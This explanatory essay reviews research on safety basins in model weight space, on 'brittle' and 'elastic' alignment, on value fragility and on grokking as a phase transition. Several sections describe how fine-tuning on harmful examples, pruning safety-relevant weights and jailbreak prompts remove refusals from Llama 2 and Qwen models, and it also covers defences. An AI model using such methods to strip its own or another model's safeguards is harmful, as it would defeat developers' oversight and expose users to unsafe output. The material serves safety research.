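Researchers picture weight space as a landscape, in which a model's position is its weights and the height of the ground is its score on some test. In a loss landscape the height is the loss, and in a safety landscape it is a measure of how often the model does something unsafe. Nobody can draw billions of dimensions, so researchers pick one direction, move the weights along it in steps and score the model at each step. The result is a graph of

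*f*(*α*) = *S*(*θ* + *αd*)

Here *θ* is the list of original weights, *d* is the direction (a list with one number for each weight), *α* sets how far to move and *S* is the score. If a toy model has the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and the direction is (0.3, 0.1, −0.2), setting *α* to 2 gives the weights 2.6, −0.8 and 0.1. Adding a second direction turns the graph into a surface with hills and valleys.

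The direction can lead from one model to another, for instance from a model before fine-tuning to the same model afterwards. It can also be random, with a separate random number for each weight.

### Flat safety and a steep drop

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* after plotting the safety of four chat models with public weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They moved each model's weights along random directions, scaled so that *α* = 0.5 changed each layer by half its overall size. At every step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the percentage it did not refuse.

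In all four models, the rate stayed near its original level for some distance and then rose almost like a step. This surprised Peng and colleagues because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which had suggested that any change to a safe model's weights would make it less safe.

The height of the step depends partly on the scoring method, a keyword search that counted any output without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. With *α* at 0.5 in either direction, Llama 2 produced only disconnected words, which would be useless to an attacker. But the model could also lose its refusals while still working. At *α* = −0.25, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly and began to answer a harmful request. At +0.25, it still refused the request, but its arithmetic became confused. Scoring the outputs with a separate AI safety classifier gave a similar basin shape.

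To reduce the graph to one number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = E[*S*max − *S*(*α*)], for *S*(*α*) < *S*max

*S*(*α*) is the attack success rate after a move of size *α*, *S*max is the worst possible rate, 100, and E is the average over moves between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions. If the rates at four points are 0, 0, 20 and 100, the condition drops the last point, and the score is the average of 100, 100 and 80, which is 93.3. As written, the formula barely measures width, because a model that refuses everything up to some distance and nothing beyond it scores 100 whatever that distance is. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future measures.

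VISAGE is also meant to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna 73.26. After fine-tuning on small sets of harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85% to 95% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89% to 97%. The scores ranked the models correctly, but a random score would rank two models correctly half the time, and both models ended up almost completely unsafe.

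The score depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. An early version of Mistral scored 74.11 with its usual system prompt and 20.78 without one. The basin is also not flat on every test. When Peng and colleagues used jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, some small random changes to the weights made the models considerably safer.

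### Most directions, the worst one and those that training takes

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the method to general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and compared random directions with chosen ones. They called the landscape along random directions "most-case" because nearly all of these directions gave the same curve.

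Each ability had a flat floor in the most-case landscape. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a typical change of 0.001 per weight, and its mathematics score stayed at 84% up to 0.0015. The drop at the edge was sometimes gradual. The coding score, for example, fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 54% at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006.

The worst-case direction is the one that does the most damage. To find it, Chen and colleagues used a program that repeatedly adjusted the direction to make the model perform worse. In every model they plotted, all abilities had collapsed by the first step along this direction.

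Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its maker's fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's refusals but left its knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

A handful of random directions might be unrepresentative, so the team estimated what share of all directions is safe. They drew 100,000 random samples, counted the safe ones and calculated the lowest true share that could plausibly have produced that count. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions keep a perfect score at a noise level of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. This is good evidence that safe directions are common, but the width of the basin is less certain. The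 paper gives the relevant noise level as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places, while its raw scores show perfect safety only up to 0.001.

Basins also grow with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had a smooth curve with hardly any floor, while the largest (32 billion) had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand fine-tuning and jailbreaks better, but they infer this from a theorem rather than from attacks on models of different sizes.

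The theorem sets a floor under a model's score after any fine-tuning, even along the worst direction. It applies to a model whose weights receive fresh random noise of size *σ*. If this noisy model scores *p* and fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance *D*, the new score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *D*/*σ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *p* at 90% and *σ* at 0.003, the guaranteed score is 61% after a move of 0.003 and only 2% after a move of 0.01. *D* is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Changing each of 7 billion weights by 0.003 therefore gives a distance of about 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the basin's radius. They compare it with the distances that real training covers.

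| Move from Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise, to the edge of the basin | about 251 |
| To its maker's own fine-tuned version | 152 |
| Back to the pretrained model it came from | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Limit of the theorem's guarantee | about 0.01 |

Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius, but about seven times as far as the guarantee reaches.

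### How much of the floor comes from the scoring

Peng and colleagues reported that the basin shape is unique to safety, because scores on knowledge tests changed gradually. Chen and colleagues found basins for the other abilities too, and they attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say the earlier knowledge tests used likelihoods, the probabilities a model assigns to answers, whereas they marked each written answer right or wrong. When they switched to likelihoods, they got a smooth curve instead of a flat floor.

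Right-or-wrong scoring can produce a flat basin floor by itself. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the more probable one. As noise increases, the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to 80%, then 60%, then 45%, but the model's answer is wrong only at 45%. This kind of scoring can also make abilities seem to appear suddenly.

Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is more than such a threshold. They gave one harmful request to nine randomly altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and had each copy always choose the most probable next word, so that only the altered weights could change the output. The wording and structure of the answers varied, but every copy refused. If the noise had been too small to change any word, the answers would have been identical.

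That rules out the simplest explanation, at least for this one request, but there could still be a threshold at the level of the whole answer. Every refusal gets the same safety score, so a model's tendency to refuse could weaken a good deal before the score moved. Whether or not such a threshold explains the floor, the floor shows that the model still refuses, but the likelihood curve is more informative about how close the model is to the edge of the basin.

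### Why random steps miss a nearby cliff

The basin can have a radius of 251 in random directions even though harmful fine-tuning needs to move the weights a distance of only 0.071, because a random step in a space with so many dimensions moves very little along any particular direction.

The squared components of a step of length 1 add up to 1. In two dimensions, each component is typically about 0.7. With a billion weights, the same total is split among a billion squares, so a typical component is 1 divided by the square root of a billion, or about 0.00003. Suppose there is a cliff 0.01 units away in one direction. Someone who walks straight towards it falls after 0.01 units, but someone who walks in a random direction gets only about 0.00003 closer with each unit, so they typically reach the cliff after about 300 units.

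*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved a rule of this kind for the inputs to classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. If the boundary between categories is nearly flat, the random noise needed to alter the result is about √*d* times as large as the smallest change that alters it, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The rule is only a rough guide for the weights of a language model. If Qwen2.5-7B had a single cliff, some random directions would reach it several times sooner than others, but Chen and colleagues found nearly identical curves. Random noise probably damages the model through many sensitive directions at once, and their combined effect varies little.

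A surface drawn from two random directions can even have the wrong shape. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) showed that the curvature in such a plot reflects the average curvature over all the original dimensions. In one example, the loss curves upward in 1,000 dimensions and downward in 900. The point is a saddle, but a plot along two random directions often looks like the bottom of a bowl.

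These pictures also don't show the path that training takes. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), whose plotting method Peng and colleagues adapted, found that training paths lie in very few dimensions, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to them and captures almost none of the path. Peng and colleagues therefore plotted fine-tuning along the line from the weights before it to the weights after it.

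### Inside the basin

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning will preserve a model's abilities as long as the model stays inside the basin. The word "inside" makes this sound obvious. They are arguing that since random changes below a certain size do no harm, deliberate changes below that size do no harm either, which doesn't follow. Their reason is that developers fine-tune a model to improve it, so the changes should be less harmful than random noise.

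Some of Chen and colleagues' own figures are evidence against this. The pretrained model that Qwen2.5-7B came from is at a distance of 26 from it, about a tenth of the basin's radius. They left pretrained models out of their tests because such models cannot hold a conversation, which the tests require. A model without the tested abilities therefore lies well within the radius.

They also trained a small model with 127 million weights and compared the effects of random noise and fine-tuning. Random noise of 0.01 per weight raised the model's loss on general text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text raised it to 4.90, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

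A wider basin may still be useful. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the small model while adding random noise to its weights, which widened its basin. When they later fine-tuned this copy on Alpaca, its loss on general text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a copy trained in the usual way. This is modest evidence that a wider basin reduces forgetting, but the experiment used a tiny model and did not measure safety.

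In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why training does more damage than noise. They assume that a model's safety depends mostly on a small number of sensitive directions. If 1,000 out of a billion directions are sensitive, a random step puts about a millionth of its squared length into them. But training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. Even if fine-tuning starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend its path into them.

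Under these conditions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time early on, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The damage therefore grows with the fourth power of time, so training for twice as long does sixteen times as much damage. This growth is smooth, but it could easily look like a sudden failure.

The experiments support part of this account. Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, a measure of how far the weights had moved along those directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The measure worked less well for a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights. The team did not measure the bending itself because that would have taken too much computation, so the fourth-power law has been shown only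 for models that meet its conditions.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, provide more evidence that some directions matter more than others. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on a new task and attacked it in four ways. Its average attack score was 53.84, where lower is safer. When they froze, during fine-tuning, the 10% of weights most relevant to safety, the score fell to 33.95. Freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43. They then rewrote the weights in new coordinates, chosen to concentrate the safety-relevant information in a few directions. Freezing 10% of these coordinates reduced the score to 14.67.

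### A plateau without a pull

Unlike a basin of attraction, a safety basin has no pull towards its centre. It is more like a table top, where a marble rests wherever it is put and falls only if it goes over the edge. Chen and colleagues use the two words interchangeably in "flat plateaus—or basins", but only "basin" suggests that a displaced model would return. Peng and colleagues write that fine-tuning drags a model out of its basin, which suggests that something was holding it there, but their measurements do not show this.

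If fine-tuning has a pull of its own, it may lead outwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, sorted harmless training examples by gradient, a measure of how strongly each example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples each. The original model had a VISAGE score of 78.5. The score fell to 65.5 with middling examples, 57.0 with random ones and 48.8 with those that had the largest gradients. (These scores use 100 directions and a range set for each model, so they are not comparable with Peng and colleagues' figures.)

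The copy trained on large-gradient examples also produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's, and further from the safety-trained model's, than the copy trained on medium-gradient examples did. Bach and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the idea that training on some harmless data undoes safety training.

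Developers can add an inward pull. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "narrow safety basin", which is long in the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version and narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Their method adds a penalty to the loss for any movement at right angles to the long direction. The penalty grows with the square of the movement, so it acts like a spring pulling the weights back towards a line. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 2 on data of which up to a fifth was harmful. On average, 4.08% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 21.52% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model did equally well on the intended task with either method.

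Yang and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing than the result itself. They argue that movement at right angles to the long direction endangers safety, but random directions are also nearly at right angles to it, and most of those are harmless over long distances. The penalty may work partly because it limits movement in almost every direction, including the few dangerous ones. It also applies only while developers train with it, so it would not restrict later fine-tuning done without it.

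## "Brittle" and "elastic" alignment

Many researchers call safety training brittle because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Others call language models elastic because fine-tuning seems to return them to the way they behaved before safety training. Both words come from the study of solid materials, where a material such as glass can be both elastic and brittle.

### How materials stretch and break

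To test a material, engineers pull on a sample and measure stress and strain. Stress is the force divided by the sample's cross-sectional area, and strain is the stretch as a fraction of the original length. Deformation is elastic if the sample springs back when the pulling stops, and plastic if some of the stretch remains. In the elastic range of most hard solids, stress is proportional to strain (Hooke's law), and the ratio of stress to strain measures stiffness.

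Strength is the largest stress that a material can bear. Toughness is the energy it absorbs before it breaks, which equals the area under a graph of stress against strain. A brittle material breaks after little deformation, almost none of it plastic. Ordinary glass typically breaks after stretching by about 0.1%, and until then it springs back completely. Mild steel also springs back from a stretch of 0.1%, but it can then stretch plastically by 20% or more, so it absorbs over a thousand times as much energy as glass before it breaks.

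Brittleness and weakness are different properties. Cast iron is fairly strong but brittle, while lead is weak but ductile, so it stretches a long way before breaking. *Robust Design in Systems Physics* (Klishin, Kirkley and colleagues, 2018) applies strength and brittleness separately to ship design. In its example, a designer must place a piece of equipment and run a cable from it to a unit in the next compartment. A type of design is strong if only a large outside demand would make the designer switch to a different type. It is brittle if the equipment can move only a short way before that switch happens. Using both words about an AI system likewise requires one measure of the push and another of how far the system moved.

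### Failure without warning

"Brittle" was already a common complaint about AI in the 1980s, when many researchers were building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis and scored about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't recognise their own limitations.

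When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and antibiotics but no representation of illness or death. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that wasn't in its database, it replied "unrecognized response", which at least revealed the problem. McCarthy's use of "brittle" keeps one feature of glass, the lack of warning before failure. The metaphor has no counterpart for stress or strain, since McCarthy gave no measure of how far a case lies outside a program's scope.

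The computer scientist John Holland and colleagues wrote about the "brittleness" of most expert systems in their 1986 book *Induction*, which Bull quotes in *Learning Classifier Systems*. The remedy they proposed was learning, so in this tradition the opposite of a brittle program is one that can learn. Their programs generated new if-then rules and strengthened the ones that led to rewards. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work, explains that well-tested rules control familiar situations, and newer rules act as hypotheses about what to do in unfamiliar ones.

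David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, uses "brittleness" in a sense closer to its origin in materials. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines it as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past those limits by finding new resources and changing priorities. An emergency room shows it when staff reorganise their work after an accident with many casualties. Graceful extensibility includes more than ductility, because a steel rod can deform but can't find new resources or change priorities. *Is toughness a better metaphor than resilience?* stays nearer to the materials and recommends "toughness" for such systems, because a material absorbs most of the energy in its plastic range.

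Woods also proposes watching for saturation, the point at which a system has no capacity left to respond. A hospital with one free bed may be treating every patient well and still be close to collapse. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise but fail less often than their design would suggest, because the people working around them handle what the systems cannot.

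### Two systems with the same average

*Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, defines brittleness as a ratio that engineers can calculate, a system's performance within its specified limits divided by its performance outside them. In this analogy, stress is the amount by which a condition exceeds its limit, and brittle fracture is a sudden, steep decline in performance.

Suppose two systems face disturbances of every size from 0 to 2, all equally common. System A never fails when the disturbance is 1 or smaller and always fails when it is larger. System B's failure rate rises steadily with the size of the disturbance, from 0% at 0 to 100% at 2.

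| Size of disturbance | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 45% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% |
| Average from 0 to 2 | 50% | 50% |

Only System A is brittle in the materials sense. If the specified limit is 1, System B succeeds 75% of the time within it and 25% of the time outside it, which gives a brittleness of 3. System A always succeeds within the limit and never outside it, so its brittleness is infinite. If disturbances were tested only up to 0.9, System A would pass every test, with no sign that it fails beyond 1, while System B's success rate would already be declining steadily. System A is still the better choice if disturbances never exceed 1, just as glass is a good material for windows even though it is brittle.

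Both systems have the same average failure rate, so the average can't show which one is brittle, and neither can the failure rate at a single level of disturbance. Testing for brittleness means increasing the disturbance in steps and looking at how the failure rate changes.

### Small changes to inputs and weights

Alignment researchers call a system "brittle" if it fails after a small change to its input or its weights, or because of a small error in the goal its developers gave it. A system that withstands one of these disturbances may not withstand another.

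In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat jailbreak prompts and the effects of harmless fine-tuning as evidence of the same brittleness. They suggest that alignment is brittle because refusals depend on a small part of the model, and they tested this idea on two Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

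First they estimated how much each weight mattered. For a weight *w* and a loss *L*, the importance score is

*I* = |*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*|

where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The score approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Wei and colleagues calculated one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions and answers. They then picked out weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary tasks, and set them to zero.

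Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all of the harmful requests. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, which are simple patterns that add up to a full table of weights, had a similar effect. In one run that removed only six ranks, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests and still scored 58% on six tests of general ability, the same as the original model.

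The "less than 3%" figure applies to some models that had lost part of their ability, because Wei and colleagues accepted any model that scored above 50% on those six tests. Three of the tests offer two choices per question and three offer four, so random guessing would average about 37.5%. A model that dropped from 58% to just over 50% would have lost almost two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

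The effects of changing the inputs and the weights also add up. When an attacker could append specially chosen text to a request or manipulate how the model's output was sampled, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to prevent most refusals.

If fine-tuning removes refusals by damaging the small set of weights they depend on, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on small samples of the Alpaca data. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards.

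| Safety-relevant weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% of all weights | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% of all weights | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% of all weights | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the weights that Wei and colleagues identified helped only when there were very few fine-tuning examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. That is plausible, but it weakens their proposal that the sparsity of these weights explains why fine-tuning undermines safety so easily, since fine-tuning evidently doesn't need to change them.

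Kim and colleagues later had more success with freezing, but they used different training data and attacks, so the results don't directly conflict. Protecting the right weights at the start may also not be enough because, according to Springer and colleagues, training can curve into sensitive directions.

The first row of the table also gives a rough curve of failure against disturbance. The original model complied with none of the harmful requests, but it complied with 53% after 10 examples and 91% after 50. The curve has no visible flat stretch before failures begin, so these refusals look more weak than brittle, though there could be a short flat stretch below 10 examples, where Wei and colleagues didn't measure. Random changes to the weights do produce the brittle pattern, as the safety basins show, so the same model can be brittle under one kind of disturbance and weak under another.

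### A spring made of data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) uses the term "elasticity" to explain why safety training is easy to undo. Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that a model fine-tuned in the opposite direction returns to that behaviour faster if the earlier training had moved it further away.

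They compare a model to two springs connected end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, so stiffness times stretch is the same for each. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, it stretches a thousandth as far. In the model, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and a change in how well the model matches that dataset corresponds to stretch:

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*KL(*P*model ‖ *P*ᵢ)

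Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and *P*model and *P*ᵢ are the probabilities of different texts under the model and the dataset. *D*KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and Δ is the change in it from further fine-tuning. Developers use far more text for pretraining than for safety training. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, further fine-tuning should disturb the model's match to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its match to the pretraining data.

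Ji and colleagues derive this from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so the researchers treat training as compressing several datasets at once. A model with limited capacity does best overall by prioritizing the largest dataset. Their theorem assumes that the new dataset is much smaller than the safety dataset, which is much smaller than the pretraining dataset. It also assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed curve, an assumption they call the theory's main limitation. The theorem is also limited because it treats the datasets as one combined set, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

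To look for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

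These losses are weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The loss on a text depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how far the model is from producing it, and the two directions used different texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, training backwards would give a lower loss even without any resistance. All of the copies had also been fine-tuned to some extent, so none of the comparisons went all the way back to the pretrained model.

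The evidence for rebound is better. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was steeper in models with more pretraining, and it also grew steeper as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Rebound also fits Bach and colleagues' evidence of a drift back towards pretrained behaviour.

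Ji and colleagues found the same effect when they reversed the order for film reviews, training on negative examples first and positive ones second. So this kind of elasticity doesn't specifically oppose alignment, and it might also make harmful fine-tuning easier to undo. Whether a return to earlier behaviour is good depends on what that behaviour was. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* lists rebound as something designers of military systems want.

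Only part of Hooke's law carries over. The theorem supports the claim about stiffness, that divergence changes less for a large dataset than for a small one. But none of the experiments multiplies dataset size by change in divergence for two datasets and checks that the products match, so the inverse proportion remains a theoretical result. The force also has no independent measure. Someone testing a spring can hang a known weight from it, but *F* in the formula is simply defined as the product on the other side.

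A stretched spring returns to its original shape when released, but a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again. Ji and colleagues' definition of elasticity requires a further dataset to bring the model back. In this respect a model is more like a bent paperclip, which has deformed plastically. Metals even have a property that resembles rebound, called the Bauschinger effect. After someone stretches a metal plastically, it often takes less stress than before to deform it in the opposite direction. Nothing in these experiments suggests that safety training wears off by itself during ordinary use, though a reader who takes "elastic" literally might expect it to.

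### Errors in a stated goal

The third use of the metaphor concerns goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. An AI could have every human value except one and still produce a worthless future. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky writes that "a single blow and all value shatters", but acknowledges that only some omissions would have this effect.

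*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about omissions of this kind. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. In one example, the designers of a video recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to maximise only the first two because these are easier to measure.

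The robot keeps improving the world according to its goal. Because resources are limited, it eventually has to take them from the attributes that its goal leaves out. Under the theorem's conditions, the human's utility must eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes.

To see what the conditions do, suppose the sum of two attributes, *a* and *b*, can't exceed 10. The robot's goal includes only *a*, so it keeps converting *b* into *a*. The third column gives the human's utility if every unit of either attribute is worth the same. The last column gives it if each extra unit is worth less than the one before, with utility −*e*^(−*a*) − *e*^(−*b*).

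| Mentioned attribute *a* | Omitted attribute *b* | Utility *a* + *b* | Utility with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 | −148 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 | −22,026 |

With diminishing returns, the human benefits at first and then loses without limit, but with constant returns the human never loses, because each unit of *a* makes up for the unit of *b* given up to get it. The theorem rules out constant returns by requiring that, for any chosen level, the possible states better than that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any change that goes far enough in one direction must become either impossible or bad.

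The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If something prevented *b* from falling below 3, the robot would stop at the third row, and the human would be better off than at the start. The human's utility also declines smoothly in this example, so even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show a sudden failure like a fracture. The disturbance that grows down the table is the amount of optimisation, while the error in the goal stays the same.

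Leaving a value out can have a very different effect from giving it slightly too little weight. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are reasonably robust once they have been fully spelled out, and that the fragile step is defining them. The two-attribute example supports this. If the robot's goal has the same form as the human's utility but gives *b* only half its proper weight, the robot stops where the human's utility is −0.0143, compared with the best possible −0.0135. Even with a hundredth of the proper weight, the human's utility is −0.07, still better than at the start. The human ends up worse off than at the start only if *b* gets less than about one four-hundredth of its proper weight, though other utility functions would give other thresholds.

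One commenter on that essay objected that things nobody tries to maximise can still exist in large quantities. People produce a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, without aiming to. Similarly, an AI might produce some of what people value as a by-product. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules this out by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up resources that the others need. The theorem is therefore most relevant to values that compete with the stated goal, and it may not apply to values that the goal happens to promote.

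But some small errors have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a goal that gives a little reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 each time it reaches its real goal but must then spend about 100 steps before it can try again, for an average of 10 per step. If its developers mistakenly give it 50, a twentieth of the real reward, for each step it stays at an intermediate stage, it will stay there and never reach the goal. A goal can thus be robust to one small error and very sensitive to another, depending on how the agent's surroundings let it collect rewards.

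Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad outcome in their model. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, then making progress on its stated goal also benefits the human. Alternatively, the human can keep updating the goal to mention whichever attributes currently matter most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to respond, and is corrigible, meaning that it doesn't interfere with the updates.

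## "Phase transition" in grokking

Researchers often describe abrupt changes in a neural network's behaviour, including jumps in ability and in misalignment, as phase transitions. In physics, a change must be more than abrupt to count as one. The best-studied case in neural networks is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve examples it has not seen.

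### Telling a transition from a steep curve

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what someone varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is a measured quantity whose value shows which phase a system is in. When water boils in an open pan, the order parameter is its density, which drops by a factor of about 1,600 at 100 °C. A transition with a jump like this is first-order. In a continuous transition, the graph of the order parameter has a sharp corner instead of a jump. The magnetisation of iron, for example, shrinks as the iron warms, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there.

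Under enough pressure, steam hotter than about 374 °C becomes as dense as liquid water, but its density rises without a jump or corner. Physicists call this smooth change a crossover. Crossovers can be steep, so nobody can rule one out by looking at a single curve.

The difference lies in what happens as the system gets larger. Physicists calculate a material's properties from its free energy,

*F* = −*T* log Σ *e*^(−*E*/*T*)

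where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over every state the material can be in, each with its energy *E*. For a finite system this is a sum of smooth curves, so the result is smooth too. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) therefore concludes that true jumps and corners, which mathematicians call singularities, occur only in infinitely large systems. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this the extended singularity theorem. A pan of water is finite, of course, but a litre contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding of the jump is far too small to measure.

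A simple example shows how size distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a molecule can be in state A or B, and a positive value of the control parameter *x* favours B. In one material, all *N* molecules must switch together, and they are in state B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Nx*)). In another, each molecule switches independently but is very sensitive to *x*, and it is in state B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−50*x*)). The table gives the average share of molecules in state B when *x* is 0.01.

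| Number of molecules | Switching together | Switching independently |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 62.2% |

With 10 molecules, the material whose molecules switch independently has the steeper curve. As the number of molecules grows, its curve stays the same. The curve for the material whose molecules switch together keeps steepening and approaches a jump at *x* = 0, so only that material has a phase transition.

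### A chain of tests

Nobody can build an infinite system, so physicists measure finite systems of several sizes and look for a trend, a method called finite-size scaling. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sequence of tests, any of which a claimed transition can fail.

To test for a phase transition, researchers first have to choose an order parameter and a way to enlarge the system without changing what kind of system it is. They then check whether the order parameter changes more steeply in larger systems. If it doesn't, the change is probably a crossover.

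They next calculate a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²)

where *m* is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over repeated measurements. At a continuous transition, changing the size of the system multiplies *m* by some factor, which cancels out of this ratio. If researchers plot *U* against the control parameter for several sizes, the curves should therefore cross near one point. Crossings that drift steadily as the system grows count against a shared transition.

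Fluctuations provide another test. In the example with molecules, *N* times the variance of the share in state B peaks at *N*/4 if the molecules switch together, but at 1/4 if they switch independently. A peak that keeps growing with system size is evidence for a transition, and one that levels off is evidence for a crossover. Asking whether a transition is first-order or continuous makes sense only if the change passes these tests.

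### Networks that learn to add late

Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, in networks that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 0 follows 96, so 50 + 60 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

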